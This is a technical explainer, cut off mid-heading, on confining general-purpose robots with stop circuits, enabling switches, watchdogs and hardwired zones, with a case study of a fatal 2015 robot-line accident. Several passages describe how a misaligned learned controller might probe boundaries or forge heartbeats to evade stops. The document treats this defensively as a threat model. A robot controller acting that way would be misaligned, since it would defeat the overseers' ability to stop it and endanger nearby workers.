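# Keeping general-purpose robots inside a fixed work area: dead-man switches, hardwired zones and limited navigation

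## What it means to confine a robot, and what a safety case must show

Confining a robot means keeping it inside an assigned work area using methods that do not depend on its own task software. Factories have long confined industrial arms by bolting them to the floor behind fences. General-purpose robots are harder to confine because they are built to do many different tasks and usually have arms, a mobile base or legs, and a learned controller, which is control software trained on data rather than written out step by step. Three constraints can keep such a robot in its area. A dead-man switch lets the robot move only while a person holds the switch. A hardwired zone has a boundary of switches or sensors that act on the robot's power or safety controller without going through its task software. Designers can also leave out human-level navigation, the ability to find a way through unfamiliar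 human spaces with doors, stairs and lifts. The three constraints come from different branches of engineering, and no single author originated the combination.

An ordinary industrial arm is safer because it repeats the same motions. *Industrial Robots and Robot System Safety*, an older guide from the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), describes one common method, in which a worker leads the arm through a task, the controller records the position of each axis 60 or more times a second, and the arm replays the recording in automatic mode. An inspector can watch a few cycles and know roughly what later ones will look like. But OSHA's updated chapter, *Industrial Robot Systems and Industrial Robot System Safety*, notes that the motion is predictable if the workpiece and the surroundings stay constant, and that complex programs contain rare movements that can surprise workers.

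Fraunhofer IPA's *Leitfaden Sicherheit Humanoider Roboter* (2025), a safety guide from a German applied-research institute, defines a humanoid partly by its ability to do widely varied work laid out for people, possibly with a high degree of autonomy. The controller of such a general-purpose robot computes each movement from what the cameras and joint sensors register at that moment. A box turned by ten degrees or a differently worded instruction can produce a path that nobody has seen before. Engineers can't list every scene the robot will meet, and so can't list every path in advance. The safety argument therefore has to rest on limits that hold whatever path the controller computes. Engineers set it out in a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated place.

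### Spaces and stops

OSHA distinguishes several volumes around a robot. The maximum space is everything that the robot's parts, tool and load can reach. Limiting devices, such as mechanical hard stops, reduce this to the restricted space, which extends to the farthest point the robot can reach after it trips the device and so includes its stopping distance. The operating space is the part of the restricted space that the robot uses while it works. The safeguarded space is the area that fences, gates or sensors protect. The maximum space is a few metres across for a bolted-down arm, but for a robot on wheels or legs it extends as far as the battery and the building allow.

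The 2025 revision of ISO 10218, the main international standard for industrial robots, allows safeguarding by scanners or light curtains instead of a fence, as Machine Design's *Warning! Explicit Content* explains. A light curtain is a row of beams that detects whatever crosses it. It can trigger a stop, but it cannot physically hold anything in.

An interlock prevents or stops motion unless a condition holds, such as a gate being closed. A safety device triggers a protective stop automatically, whereas a person triggers an emergency stop by pressing the red button. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements — Part 2* (2025) lists the two stops under separate headings. An emergency stop works only if somebody notices the danger and reaches the button in time, so a safety case cannot rely on it. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (Ding, Cui and colleagues, 2026),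 a Siemens study, accordingly treats the light curtain around the robot as primary protection and the button as a supplement.

Stops also differ in what happens to the power:

- Category 0 cuts power at once: a contactor (a heavy switch worked by an electric coil) opens, and the arm's brakes clamp.
- Category 1 brings the machine to rest and then cuts power: an arm swinging a heavy casting slows down under control before the contactor opens.
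- Category 2 brings the machine to rest and keeps power on: an arm holds still while a worker takes a part from it, then carries on.

Category 2 saves time and reduces wear on the contactors, according to OSHA, but only the control system keeps the robot still. Something must keep monitoring the standstill, and any movement must trigger an immediate stop. ÚNMS SR's *STN EN ISO 13849-1* (2023), the Slovak edition of a European standard, reflects this difference by matching Categories 0 and 1 to one legal requirement and Category 2 to another.

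### How often a stop may fail

Every stop relies on parts that can break. ISO 13849-1, the standard for safety-related control systems, grades a safety function from a to e by its average probability of a dangerous failure per hour. A failure is dangerous if it leaves the function unable to act when needed; a fault that stops the robot unnecessarily does not count. *Functional safety of machine controls* (Hauke, Schaefer and colleagues, 2019), a manual from the research institute of Germany's statutory accident insurers, gives the bands in the first two columns below. The third column is calculated from these by division, assuming the machine runs continuously.

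| Performance level | Dangerous failures per hour | Average time between them |
|---|---|---|
| a | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 1 to 11 years |
| b | 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 11 to 38 years |
| c | 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 38 to 114 years |
| d | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 114 to 1,140 years |
| e | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 1,140 to 11,400 years |

These are averages over many machines. Nobody expects a relay to last a thousand years.

A rough calculation shows why a second channel and regular self-checks raise the grade. Suppose one channel for cutting the power fails dangerously at a rate λ of 10⁻⁶ per hour, the lowest rate in level c. If a second, independent channel with the same failure rate can also cut the power, protection is lost only when both have failed. If a test every τ hours finds and clears any fault, the chance that both channels fail within one interval is about (λτ)², or λ²τ per hour. With no test in a service life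 of 20 years (175,200 hours), the rate is about 1.8 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, which is level d. With a daily test, it is 2.4 × 10⁻¹¹ per hour, far lower than level e requires.

The last figure is too optimistic, because some causes, such as a voltage surge or a design mistake repeated in both channels, can make both fail together. Ding and colleagues cite a conservative assumption that 10% of failures have shared causes. In the example, these causes alone contribute 10⁻⁷ failures per hour, which puts the pair on the border between d and e, still with only a tenth of the failure rate of one channel.

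The standard sorts control systems by how they handle faults, into classes that it also, confusingly, calls Categories. In its Category 2, a single channel is tested periodically, and a fault can go unnoticed between tests. In Category 3, no single fault disables the safety function. Category 4 also requires that faults be detected before they can accumulate. IEEE's *Safety of Machinery Does ISO 13849 1 2023 work for you* (2023) shows that the latest edition still uses the architecture, the failure rate of the components, and diagnostic coverage. Diagnostic coverage is the rate of detectable dangerous failures divided by the rate of all dangerous failures, and Category 4 requires it to be more than 99%.

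The failure rates of the parts in a safety chain add up. In a Siemens emergency-stop circuit that Ding and colleagues use as a reference, the button and its monitoring contribute 0.9 × 10⁻⁹ dangerous failures per hour, the safety controller 5.0 × 10⁻⁹ and a pair of contactors 1.45 × 10⁻⁹. The total, about 7.4 × 10⁻⁹, comfortably meets level e, and two thirds of it comes from the controller's electronics. But such sums describe parts that wear out in the conditions they were designed for. Hauke and colleagues warn that even the best figures don't help if someone uses the product wrongly or in the wrong environment.

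### One gate, two circuits

In a fenced cell with one gate and one robot, a 24-volt supply can feed a wire that runs through a switch on the gate to the coil of a contactor, whose main contacts carry the current for the robot's motors. While the gate stays shut, current flows through the coil and holds the main contacts together. When someone opens the gate, its movement forces the switch open, the coil loses current, a spring pushes the main contacts apart and the motors lose power. A cut wire has the same effect. A robot manual on ManualsOnline specifies this kind of switch for the entrance of a safety fence. The switch must be electrically independent, closed in normal operation and forced open mechanically, and it must not reset automatically.

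In a second cell, the gate switch is wired to an input on the computer that directs the robot's work. The program reads the input many times a second and commands the motors to halt if the gate is open. In normal operation, the two cells appear to work the same way. But the second robot stops only if the program is running, reads the right input, has not overwritten the value, and still sends the command. A crash, a bad update or an intruder can make any of these steps fail, and the motors still have power while the gate is open.

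The hardwired version can also fail, because the contactor's main contacts can weld together, and then opening the gate has no effect. Builders therefore put two contactors in series and have the circuit check that both open, which is how the pair in the Siemens example gets its low failure rate.

A hardwired system can still include software. A safety controller, a separate computer with its own redundancy and self-tests, can monitor the gate and open the contactors. iTeh Standards' *Robotics — Safety requirements — Part 1* lists software-based limits on motion alongside mechanical and electro-mechanical ones. The safety software does need to be kept separate from the ordinary software. Hauke and colleagues prefer to run the two programs on different controllers, but they accept, mainly because of cost, that engineers may write both with one set of tools. In that case the ordinary program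 must never overwrite a safety variable, and engineers may not combine safety and ordinary signals with an OR. A rule such as "Run if the gate is shut OR if the camera software finds nobody" would let the robot run with the gate open whenever the camera software failed to detect someone.

### The four claims

The safety case for a general-purpose robot in a fixed area must support four claims: the robot cannot leave the area, people cannot be inside while it moves dangerously, stopping it leaves it harmless, and its own controller cannot change any of this.

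To show that the robot cannot leave, the builder has to identify what stops it at the boundary and account for the stopping distance. A robot moving at one metre per second, with a safety chain that takes half a second to react, travels half a metre past the line before it starts braking. A solid wall avoids this problem, provided the robot cannot climb it or knock it over. Gates need more thought than they do around a welding arm, because a robot with hands made for human tools may also be able to open a latch.

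A safety case must show that people are kept out during dangerous motion, and many recorded accidents involve a failure to do this. OSHA describes a service worker who cleaned the reflector of a light beam while the robot was in automatic mode. The clean sensor sent a valid signal, and the robot resumed its path and struck the worker. No equipment had failed, but the system lacked a rule that motion may resume only after a deliberate reset by someone who can see that the space is empty. The safety case must also cover the times when people have to go in with the power on, for programming or repair. Industrial practice then limits the robot's speed to 250 millimetres per second and gives the worker a hand-held enabling switch, the industrial form of the dead-man switch.

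Whether a robot is harmless after a stop depends on gravity and stored energy. Hauke and colleagues leave motors out of the safety function where the machine poses no hazard without power, but they call for extra mechanical brakes on a vertical axis, which would otherwise drop. A walking robot falls over when it loses power, which is also a hazard.

The other three claims depend on the claim about the controller, which covers both settings, such as the speed limit and the coordinates of a zone, and hardware that the robot could touch. OSHA suggests comparing checksums of the safety settings (short codes computed from the stored values) as a quick way to see whether anything has changed since the last inspection. A checksum reveals a change only after it has happened. To prevent changes, the task computer must have no connection through which it can write to the safety controller, and reset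 buttons and safety cables must be out of the robot's reach.

### Four dangers

How much evidence each claim needs, and of what kind, depends on what might go wrong.

Performance levels measure the danger of malfunction, such as a worn relay, a failed sensor or a software fault that sends an arm the wrong way. They do not measure human error, which can cause an accident even when every component works. Studies in Sweden and Japan that OSHA cites found that many robot accidents happen during installation, testing, programming and maintenance, when people work close to the machine and some safeguards may be off. A higher-grade gate switch does little to protect a technician who is already inside the gate, while procedures, training and a lock on the power supply do more.

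Hijacking means that an outsider takes over the controller. The "unauthorized access" in OSHA's list of hazards refers to people who walk into the robot's space, not to intruders on a network, but Occupational Health & Safety, a trade magazine, had already raised the case of a disgruntled former employee who reprograms a robot to hurt people in 2018. The contents of ISO's 2025 standard include a heading for cybersecurity. Failure rates are of little help against hijacking because they rest on the assumption that faults occur at random and that two channels seldom fail together. An attacker who can reach both channels can disable them at the same time.

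A controller can have wrong goals even when its hardware works, its software runs as trained and no outsider controls it, because training can produce behaviour that the operators did not want. A robot trained to keep a production line supplied might head for a parts rack outside the boundary and keep trying one gate after another. A random fault would send a robot against the boundary only occasionally and at no particular spot, but a controller with wrong goals could test the weakest point all day.

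To guard against a robot with wrong goals, the builder has to show that nothing the robot's controller can send, and nothing the robot can touch, alters the boundary or the stop. This proof covers only part of the hijacking problem, because an intruder may come in through the safety controller's maintenance port, which the robot never uses. A person with the engineering password can then change the boundary or the stop, even if the robot can't.

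## The dead-man switch on an industrial robot's teaching control

Technicians often teach an industrial arm its positions while standing beside it, inside the fence. They use a teach pendant, a handheld control with keys that drive the arm and store each position. *Experimental Evaluation of Emergency Stop Buttons on Hand-Held Teach Pendants* (Collins, 1989) cites a 1977 Japanese survey in which 33% of robot injuries involved programming. Erroneous robot movements caused half of those injuries, and faults in the machines working with the robot caused the other half.

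The technician's main protection is the enabling switch, or dead-man switch, on the pendant. OSHA defines it as a switch that, when released, stops the robot and any associated equipment that could be dangerous. Stopping the other machines matters because so many of the injuries began with them.

### Why the switch has three positions

The dead-man switch comes from the railways. The driver of an early electric train often worked alone, and if he collapsed the train could run on, so engineers fitted a sprung handle or pedal that cut the power and applied the brakes when he released it. But a driver who slumped onto a pedal could keep it pressed, so railways later added vigilance controls, which stop the train unless the driver responds at regular intervals.

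A simple two-position (on-off) switch has a similar weakness on a robot. Jeff Fryman, then director of standards development at the US Robotic Industries Association, explained in Control Design's *Machinery Safeguarding Design* (2002) that many frightened people tighten their grip instead of letting go. A tighter grip on a two-position switch keeps the arm moving.

The modern switch therefore has two off positions with an on position between them. When the technician releases it, its contacts are open and the robot cannot move. A light squeeze closes the contacts and lets the robot move, and a hard squeeze opens them again. Epson's *Enable Switch* labels the last position "panic". In a design Fryman describes, a light spring pushes the switch back to off when the hand relaxes, and a much stiffer one gives way only when the hand clenches. IDEC's *What is a 3-position enabling switch?*, a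 manufacturer's guide, adds that the contacts stay open while the switch returns from the clenched position. Otherwise the robot would restart when the technician's hand relaxed after a fright and the switch passed back through the middle position.

The published evidence for clenching is thin. Fryman refers to studies without naming them. *Operation of enabling switches*, a product manual, quotes the older US robot standard, which says only that "tests" have shown both clenching and letting go. The design doesn't depend on how common each reaction is, because both stop the arm. The switch doesn't protect someone who freezes without changing grip or doesn't notice the danger.

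The switch contains two sets of contacts in case one welds shut. The robot may move when both are closed. If only one is closed, a monitoring relay stops the robot and prevents a restart. According to IDEC, such a system must normally meet performance level d with a two-channel Category 3 structure. KEBA's *The new robotics standard ISO 10218* (2024), an interview with staff at a pendant maker, reports that the 2025 revision of ISO 10218 no longer requires two channels if the rate of dangerous failures is low enough.

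### A teaching session from key to stop

The technician first uses a key to switch the mode selector from automatic to manual reduced speed. ANSI, the US standards institute, says the selector should lock in each position, for instance with a removable key. A technician who pockets the key prevents a colleague from switching the robot back to automatic.

The speed limit of 250 millimetres per second applies in this mode. IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots* confirms that ISO 10218-2:2025 keeps this limit and makes the reduced-speed function mandatory. KEBA's staff explain that a safety function must monitor the speed of all but very weak robots, so the technician doesn't have to trust the program that moves the arm. In September 2026 the European Union listed both parts of the standard as harmonised, which means a machine built to them is presumed to meet the legal safety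 requirements they cover.

The technician then carries the pendant through the gate. ABB's *Safe use of the Teach Pendant Unit* requires this so that nobody outside can take control of the robot. Squeezing the switch halfway turns the motors on, but the arm stays still until the technician also presses a direction key. When the arm reaches the right place, the technician stores the position and releases the switch.

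Letting go of the switch triggers a protective stop. IBF Solutions lists level d as the default for this function and level c for the emergency stop. Fryman's reason for such a difference is that the circuit behind a safeguard has to work even when the person hasn't noticed the hazard or a failed sensor.

Some faults appear only at working speed, so ISO 10218 also provides for a manual high-speed mode. *Robot stopping functions*, a robot manual, describes a hold-to-run button for this mode. To keep the robot moving, the operator must hold down this button as well as the enabling switch, which permits motion.

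### How far the arm travels before it stops

The arm keeps moving while the person reacts, while the safety circuit responds and while the brakes slow it down. If v is its speed and it brakes evenly, the distance is:

d = v × (person's reaction time + circuit's response time + half the braking time)

Suppose the circuit takes 0.1 seconds and braking takes 0.2 seconds. An arm moving at 250 millimetres per second travels 25 millimetres before the brakes act and another 25 as it slows to a stop. The person's reaction time usually adds more. *A Model of Human Reaction Time to Dangerous Robot Arm Movements* (Helander, Karwan and Etherton, 1987) reports a pilot experiment in which nine men hit a button when an arm overran its expected target. At this speed they took about 0.31 seconds, which adds 78 millimetres and brings the total to about 130 millimetres.

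Those men had practised and knew that an overrun might come. Helander and colleagues also describe a 1984 experiment by Sugimoto and others in which subjects pressed a key to raise the arm and it unexpectedly moved towards them instead. They took 0.53 seconds on average to press the stop button, and a reaction two standard deviations slower than average took 1.42 seconds. In that time an arm moving at 250 millimetres per second travels 355 millimetres, and the machine's own 50 millimetres brings the total to about 40 centimetres. A worker teaching a robot might have his face only 20 to 30 centimetres away.

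An enabling switch saves some of this time because the operator is already holding it and only has to let go. Collins asked 12 men to hold down a touch pad, let go when a robot moved erratically, and then press an emergency stop on a mock pendant. Moving from the pad to the button took 0.11 to 0.17 seconds on average, depending on the button's size and position. An enabling switch makes that movement unnecessary, which saves up to 42 millimetres of robot travel. The robot still travels about 36 centimetres during the slow reaction.

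A Japanese safety association recommended 14 centimetres per second, at which the arm moves about 20 centimetres during the slow reaction. Helander and colleagues called the 25-centimetre limit "clearly arbitrary". On these figures, that limit gives a typical technician time to stop the arm but leaves no margin for a slow one working close to it.

### Watchdogs

A watchdog applies the dead-man principle without a person. One device sends a short signal, the heartbeat, at regular intervals, and each heartbeat resets a timer in another device. If the timer runs out, the machine stops. A broken cable, a crashed computer or a lost radio link therefore stops the machine even if nobody notices the fault. Wireless stop pendants for humanoids use such timers, and so does PROFIsafe, a protocol for safety messages on factory networks.

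Engineers must choose how long the timer waits. If the wait is too short, a few lost messages stop a healthy robot, and if it is too long, the robot keeps moving after a real failure. In the example in the table below, a transmitter sends 50 heartbeat messages a second, the radio link loses 1% of them at random, and the robot moves at one metre per second. The last column excludes braking distance.

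| Timeout | Heartbeats lost in a row | False stops | Travel before the stop begins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 milliseconds | 2 | about 18 an hour | 4 cm |
| 60 milliseconds | 3 | one every 5.6 hours | 6 cm |
| 100 milliseconds | 5 | one every 6 years | 10 cm |

The last row is a harder choice than it looks because real radio links tend to lose messages in bursts, for example when a steel cabinet comes between the transmitter and the receiver. To avoid a false stop during a half-second gap, the timer has to wait longer than half a second, and the robot travels more than 50 centimetres before the stop begins. Frequent false stops also give people a reason to lengthen the timeout or bypass the watchdog.

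If a separate routine sends the heartbeat, the signal can also continue after the main program has failed. Programmers reduce this risk by sending the heartbeat only after the main program has completed its checks. Even then, a hijacked controller or one with the wrong goal can send every heartbeat on time while it drives the robot somewhere dangerous.

### How people defeat the switch

Holding a switch halfway for hours is tiring, and a technician can tape or clamp it in place. The three-position design makes taping or clamping harder, because the switch must stay in the middle position without being pressed too far. ABB forbids disabling the device and tells programmers to release it whenever the robot doesn't have to move, which also rests the hand.

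Surveys have estimated how often people defeat machine safeguards in general, but not enabling switches separately. For *Current figures on the defeating of safeguards*, Germany's statutory accident insurers (DGUV) surveyed 839 people, mostly safety professionals, between 2020 and 2022. The respondents estimated that, on average, people had defeated safeguards on 27.2% of machines, permanently on 10%. Asked which jobs led to this most often, 63.3% named troubleshooting and 52.1% named setting up. People do both jobs close to the machine, where they would rely on an enabling switch.

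The survey groups two-hand controls, which work only while a person presses both buttons, with light barriers and pressure mats. Only 14.9% of respondents thought that people defeated these devices frequently or permanently, compared with 45.4% for movable guards such as gates. People may therefore defeat hold-type controls less often than gates, but the group is too mixed to confirm this, and all the figures are volunteers' estimates.

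About a quarter of respondents knew of an accident in their companies caused by a defeated safeguard, and EUROGIP's *Germany* (2022), a French report on the same survey, puts the national total at roughly 10,000 injuries a year. DGUV's *Manipulation von Schutzeinrichtungen* (2021) describes a death at a glass-grinding machine whose light barrier someone had removed. A court sentenced the company's management to imprisonment and a fine for tolerating the removal.

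According to the 2021 guidance, people often defeat safeguards because the machine has no suitable mode for work they have to do by hand. They may bypass a gate switch for a rare repair and never restore it. The enabling switch helps by giving technicians a permitted way to move the robot with the gate open. But if a fault never appears at 250 millimetres per second, they have a reason to bypass the gate and run the robot in automatic mode. A manual high-speed mode lets them look for the fault at higher speeds without bypassing the gate.

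Designers can also make the switch harder to cheat. *Safety*, a Michigan Tech course, lists anti-tie-down logic among the requirements for a robot cell. This logic prevents a start if the control is already pressed, so the person must release it and press it again. Taping the control down before the start therefore fails, but taping it down afterwards works until the next start. *Operation of enabling switches* shows another arrangement, in which the machine runs automatically only while the handheld switch is in its place at the interlock, so taking the switch into the cell leaves the machine in manual.

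Technicians can also misuse a switch without taping it, by having one person hold it while another works beside the arm. If the arm startles the second person, their reflexes won't stop it because they have no switch to release or squeeze. Universal Robots' *Three Position Enabling Device* allows one external switch in addition to the one on the pendant, so a third person in the cell would have none.

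The switch does not protect a person who enters the cell without using it. Hackaday's *How Industrial Robot Safety Was Written In Blood* (2026) recounts the death of Kenji Urada, a Japanese maintenance worker, in 1981. He climbed over a fence that would have cut the power if he had unhooked it, accidentally activated the arm in manual mode, and was crushed. His colleagues did not know how to turn the robot off. A three-position switch guards against this kind of accidental touch, because a direction key does nothing unless somebody is also holding the switch halfway. It also stops the robot without bystanders having to find the right control, provided the victim's hand lets go of the switch or clenches it.

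### One person for every robot

An autonomous robot chooses its own movements, so the person holding the switch only watches. For the switch to protect people, each robot needs one attentive person holding its switch whenever it runs. A robot that runs day and night needs 8,760 hours of supervision a year, or almost five supervisors if each works 1,800 hours. At an assumed labour cost of $30 an hour, that comes to about $263,000 a year, which few employers would pay for a robot meant to save labour.

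Periodic renewal, which resembles the railway vigilance control, is much cheaper. A person checks the robot and renews its permission to move, and the robot stops if the permission lapses. If each check takes 30 seconds and each permission lasts ten minutes, one robot takes up 5% of a person's time, or about $13,000 a year, and one person could in theory supervise 20 robots. In practice the number would be lower, because checks would fall due at the same time and problems would take longer than 30 seconds to handle.

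Renewal pays for this saving with a longer delay. A robot that goes wrong just after a check can keep going for ten minutes, which at one metre per second is 600 metres. Let s be the length of a check, T the time between checks and v the robot's speed. The share of a person's time is s/T and the distance the robot can cover is vT, so:

share of a person × distance = s × v

If each check takes 30 seconds and the robot moves at one metre per second, the distance it can travel between renewals multiplied by the share of a supervisor's time spent checking it is always 30 metres, so halving the distance doubles the labour. Even if a supervisor checked a single robot continuously, it could still travel up to 30 metres between renewals. A quicker check would shorten the distance, but a person who presses the button without looking provides no supervision.

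Continuous holding stops the robot sooner only if the holder stays alert. Helander and colleagues model the decision to stop with signal detection theory, which describes how people separate a real signal from noise. The best threshold for acting is:

β = g × (1 − p)/p

Here p is the share of movements that are dangerous, and g is the ratio of what is at stake in judging safe movements to what is at stake in judging dangerous ones. In their experiment, at least three movements in every 30 were overruns, so β was at most 9g. If an autonomous robot made one dangerous movement in 10,000, β would be 9,999g, and an ideal observer would wait for evidence more than a thousand times as strong before stopping it. People adjust less than the formula predicts, but a supervisor who has watched a robot work correctly for months would probably still react more slowly than the people in the experiment.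 Pressure to keep a production line moving raises the threshold for stopping the robot further.

Letting go of a held switch wired directly into the power circuit stops a hijacked robot as surely as a faulty one, because an intruder on the network cannot close the switch's contacts. The holder still has to recognise that something is wrong, and a controller with the wrong goal may produce movements that look like ordinary work. If permission to move is instead sent as a message through the robot's task computer, an intruder who controls that computer can forge it. A renewal button or an unattended switch, like a reset button, must be kept out of the robot's reach.

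Neither version sets a boundary, so a robot can walk out of its work area while its supervisor is holding the switch or before its current permission runs out.

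## A fatal accident between two robot cells: Wanda Holbrook, 2015

A teach pendant controls one robot, but the technician holding it may be within reach of others. Wanda Holbrook, a 57-year-old maintenance technician, was in this position when she died on 7 July 2015 at the Ventra plant in Ionia, Michigan, which made trailer hitches for Ford pickup trucks. She was dealing with a fault on one robot when a robot from another section of the line crushed her head. FOX 17's *Employee dies in industrial accident in Ionia* (2015) reported that she had worked in the plant's maintenance department for 12 years.

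The fullest public account is *Holbrook v. Prodomax Automation Ltd. et al* (2021), an opinion by Judge Hala Jarbou of the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Michigan in a lawsuit brought by Holbrook's husband. The judge drew on depositions, an accident report and the state inspector's notes. No jury had weighed this evidence, but the two sides agreed on the most likely sequence of events.

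### How the line worked

The line had six enclosed zones separated by walls that could rise and fall. During production the walls stayed partly lowered so that robots could pass parts across. A robot in zone 130 placed hitch parts in two fixtures in zone 140, where other robots welded them. A robot in zone 150 then reached over, took out the finished hitch and set it aside to cool.

Each zone had at least one door. To go in, a worker pressed a request button outside the door and waited for a light to turn green. The button stopped the robots in that zone and raised its walls, while the rest of the line kept running. The zone's robots could not resume automatic work while the door was open, so the worker then had to put a tagged lock on it to prevent anyone from closing it. A programmable logic controller (PLC), a type of industrial computer, controlled how and when the robots moved and how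 the line responded to an open door.

### What both sides agreed, and what the husband alleged

The zone 150 robot reached over the lowered wall for a hitch that was sitting crookedly in its fixture, could not pull it free, and stopped with its arm across the wall. Holbrook entered zone 150 and would have seen the problem. To free the arm, she had to take the robot's pendant into zone 140. The procedure was to go back out, walk to the zone 140 door and press the button. Instead she climbed over the wall, which stood 37 inches (94 centimetres) above a platform in front of it. The wall had not risen when she shut down zone 150 because the robot's arm was lying across it.

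Because nobody had asked to enter zone 140, its robots still had power and the wall to zone 130 stayed down. After Holbrook moved the stuck arm, sensors in zone 140 apparently registered an empty fixture although a hitch was still in it. A shift of four millimetres was enough to cause this error. The zone 130 robot brought the next part and pinned her head against the hitch. The zone 140 robots then tried to weld the new part and burned her face. Nobody knows why she climbed the wall, and Judge Jarbou wrote that it was unclear exactly what had happened at the fixture.

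Holbrook's husband had described the accident differently when he sued in March 2017. Courthouse News' *Work Robot Blamed for Michigan Woman's Death* quotes his claim that the zone 130 robot should never have entered zone 140. *Robot kills worker on assembly line, raising concerns about human-robot collaboration* (Forrest, 2017) shows that he made this claim "upon information and belief", a phrase lawyers use when a client believes something but does not know it first-hand. Some news reports then said the robot had entered a forbidden area. But both sides later accepted that this robot normally delivered its parts to zone 140. It should not have gone there while a person was inside, but the controller had no signal that anyone was.

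A more reliable door switch would not have saved her, because the zone 140 door stayed shut and even a switch of the highest performance level would have correctly signalled that.

### The fine and the lawsuit

State regulators proposed a $7,000 fine, according to the Associated Press' *Michigan Company Fined In Employee's Death By Robot* (2016). Ventra paid workers' compensation until April 2016, when it claimed that Holbrook had been acting outside the scope of her employment. It later settled for $125,000, according to the District Court's earlier opinion in *Holbrook v. Prodomax Automation Ltd. et al*. Michigan law makes workers' compensation the only remedy against an employer, so Holbrook's husband sued companies connected with the line instead.

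One robot maker left the case in August 2019 after the judge found that none of its machines were involved, according to Law360's list of news reports on the case, *Holbrook v. Prodomax Automation Ltd. et al*. *It Wasn't Me* (2019), an article by the law firm Butler Snow, explains that the company's engineer had visited the site and seen none of its robots near the accident. FANUC, which made the line's robots, left by agreement in June 2021. That September, Judge Jarbou dismissed the claims against Flex-N-Gate, the Ventra affiliate that had ordered the line.

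That left Prodomax, the Canadian company that had designed and built the line. Prodomax argued that Holbrook had misused the line in a way the company could not have foreseen. Judge Jarbou rejected this because Prodomax's own engineering manager had testified that the walls, even when lowered, were there to stop people crossing between zones. Four product liability claims against Prodomax survived, but the judge did not decide whether the design was defective. She allowed that the line might have been as safe as anyone could reasonably expect. Law360's list ends with that day's rulings and does not record how the claims ended.

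She also ruled that the PLC program was a product, or part of one, so Michigan's product liability law and its cap on damages applied. *Software Liability* (2022), an article by the law firm Faegre Drinker, notes that courts have largely found that software is not a product and that her ruling may be an outlier. If other courts follow her ruling, injured people could challenge the choice of which door stops which robot as a design defect, even when that choice exists only in code.

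### Which gate must stop which robot

The husband's main technical argument was that opening any door should have stopped the whole line. Within hours of the death, the line had a new program that did this, at least for zones 130, 140 and 150.

In a smaller example, two cells stand side by side, each with one gate and one robot. Robot 2 welds parts at a station in cell 2, and robot 1 reaches across the partition from cell 1 to deliver them. Wiring each gate only to the robot behind it would be wrong, because robot 1 also enters cell 2. The table compares this wiring with two correct versions.

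| Gate 1 | Gate 2 | Wrong: each gate stops only its own robot | Correct if nobody can cross the partition | Correct if people can climb it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| shut | shut | both run | both run | both run |
| open | shut | robot 2 runs | robot 2 runs | neither runs |
| shut | open | **robot 1 runs and can hit a person at the station** | neither runs | neither runs |
| open | open | neither runs | neither runs | neither runs |

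To correct the dangerous row, the builder wires contacts from both gate switches in series in the circuit that feeds robot 1's contactor, so that opening either gate cuts that robot's power. Robot 2 cannot reach into cell 1, so it may keep running while gate 1 is open, provided the partition keeps people out of cell 2. If people can climb over the partition, opening either gate has to stop both robots.

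The same reasoning works for any number of gates and robots. Gate g must stop robot r if there is any place p that a person can get to from the gate and that the robot can also reach:

stop(g, r) = true if, for some p, person(g, p) AND robot(r, p)

At Ventra, a person who came in through the zone 150 door could climb to the fixtures in zone 140, which the zone 130 robot could reach. Opening the zone 150 door therefore had to stop a robot two zones away. The original program was safe only if nobody crossed the wall. For a robot on wheels or legs, opening any gate into the area where it can travel has to stop it.

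Stopping the whole line loses a lot of production. Suppose each of six zones needs one ten-minute visit in an eight-hour shift. If each visit stops only the zone being visited, each zone loses ten minutes, or 2% of the shift, but if each visit stops all six, each zone loses an hour, or 12.5%. The real difference would be smaller, because zones that depend on each other for parts soon stop anyway, but the lost production still gives people a reason to bypass the doors.

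A narrower rule would also have covered this accident. The controller could treat two neighbouring zones as separate only while a sensor confirms that the wall between them is fully raised. Because the stuck robot was holding the wall down, opening the zone 150 door would have shut down zone 140 too and raised the wall between zones 140 and 130. If that wall had also jammed, zone 130 would have stopped as well.

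The plant added its new rule to the PLC program, where an intruder could delete it just as quickly. Contacts wired in series would therefore protect better against hijacking.

### Limiting how far an arm can reach

Builders can also limit the movement of the arm itself. The simplest device is a mechanical stop, a steel block or pin that a joint hits at the end of its permitted range. It needs no power or software, so it still works when the controller has crashed or an intruder has taken it over. It does have to absorb the energy of the moving arm. If the arm and its load are equivalent to 200 kilograms at two metres from the base, and the base turns at 100 degrees a second, that mass moves at about 3.5 metres a second. Its energy is:

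E = ½mv² = ½ × 200 × 3.5² ≈ 1,200 joules

A stop that gives way by two centimetres must then withstand an average force of about 60,000 newtons, roughly the weight of six tonnes, even if the motor is no longer pushing. Doubling the speed quadruples the energy. A stop can fail if a heavier tool or a faster program exceeds its rating, if an earlier collision has cracked its bolts, or if someone removes it.

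A limit switch acts earlier. At a set angle, a cam on the joint pushes a contact open and cuts the motor power, just as a hardwired gate switch does, whatever the task software commands. If the circuit takes 0.1 seconds to respond and the brakes take 0.4 seconds, an arm turning at 100 degrees a second overshoots by 30 degrees, or about a metre at a reach of two metres, so the builder has to set the switch that far inside the boundary. A loose cam or a welded contact can disable the switch.

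Safety-rated software limits do the same job by calculation. A safety controller reads the joint angles, usually through two channels that it compares, and stops the arm if it leaves the permitted range. An axis limit restricts a single joint. A space limit restricts the position of the whole arm, which the controller works out from the angles and the lengths of the links. For an arm with two links of lengths L₁ and L₂ moving in a horizontal plane, the distance of the tip from the base in one direction is:

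x = L₁ cos θ₁ + L₂ cos(θ₁ + θ₂)

Here θ₁ is the angle of the first link and θ₂ the angle of the second relative to it. The controller triggers a stop before x plus the stopping distance passes the boundary. The builder can therefore draw a box that follows the shape of the cell, whereas a stop on the base joint blocks off a whole wedge of floor. The limit still works if the task program crashes or sends a wrong movement command, and the comparison can catch a faulty sensor. However, anyone with the password can change the box. The limit also depends on correct measurements. If the gripper holds a 40-centimetre part that the settings leave out, the part can stick out 40 centimetres beyond the boundary while the calculated position is still inside.

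The zone 130 robot had to cross into zone 140 to deliver parts, so none of these devices would have suited it if set permanently at the wall. A software limit that applied only when someone was in zone 140 would have needed a signal that a person was there, and the line had none. The builder could instead have used a turntable or shuttle to carry parts between the zones. A steel stop could then have kept each arm on its own side, but the line would have needed another machine and more floor space.

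### Why a gate interlock does not replace lockout

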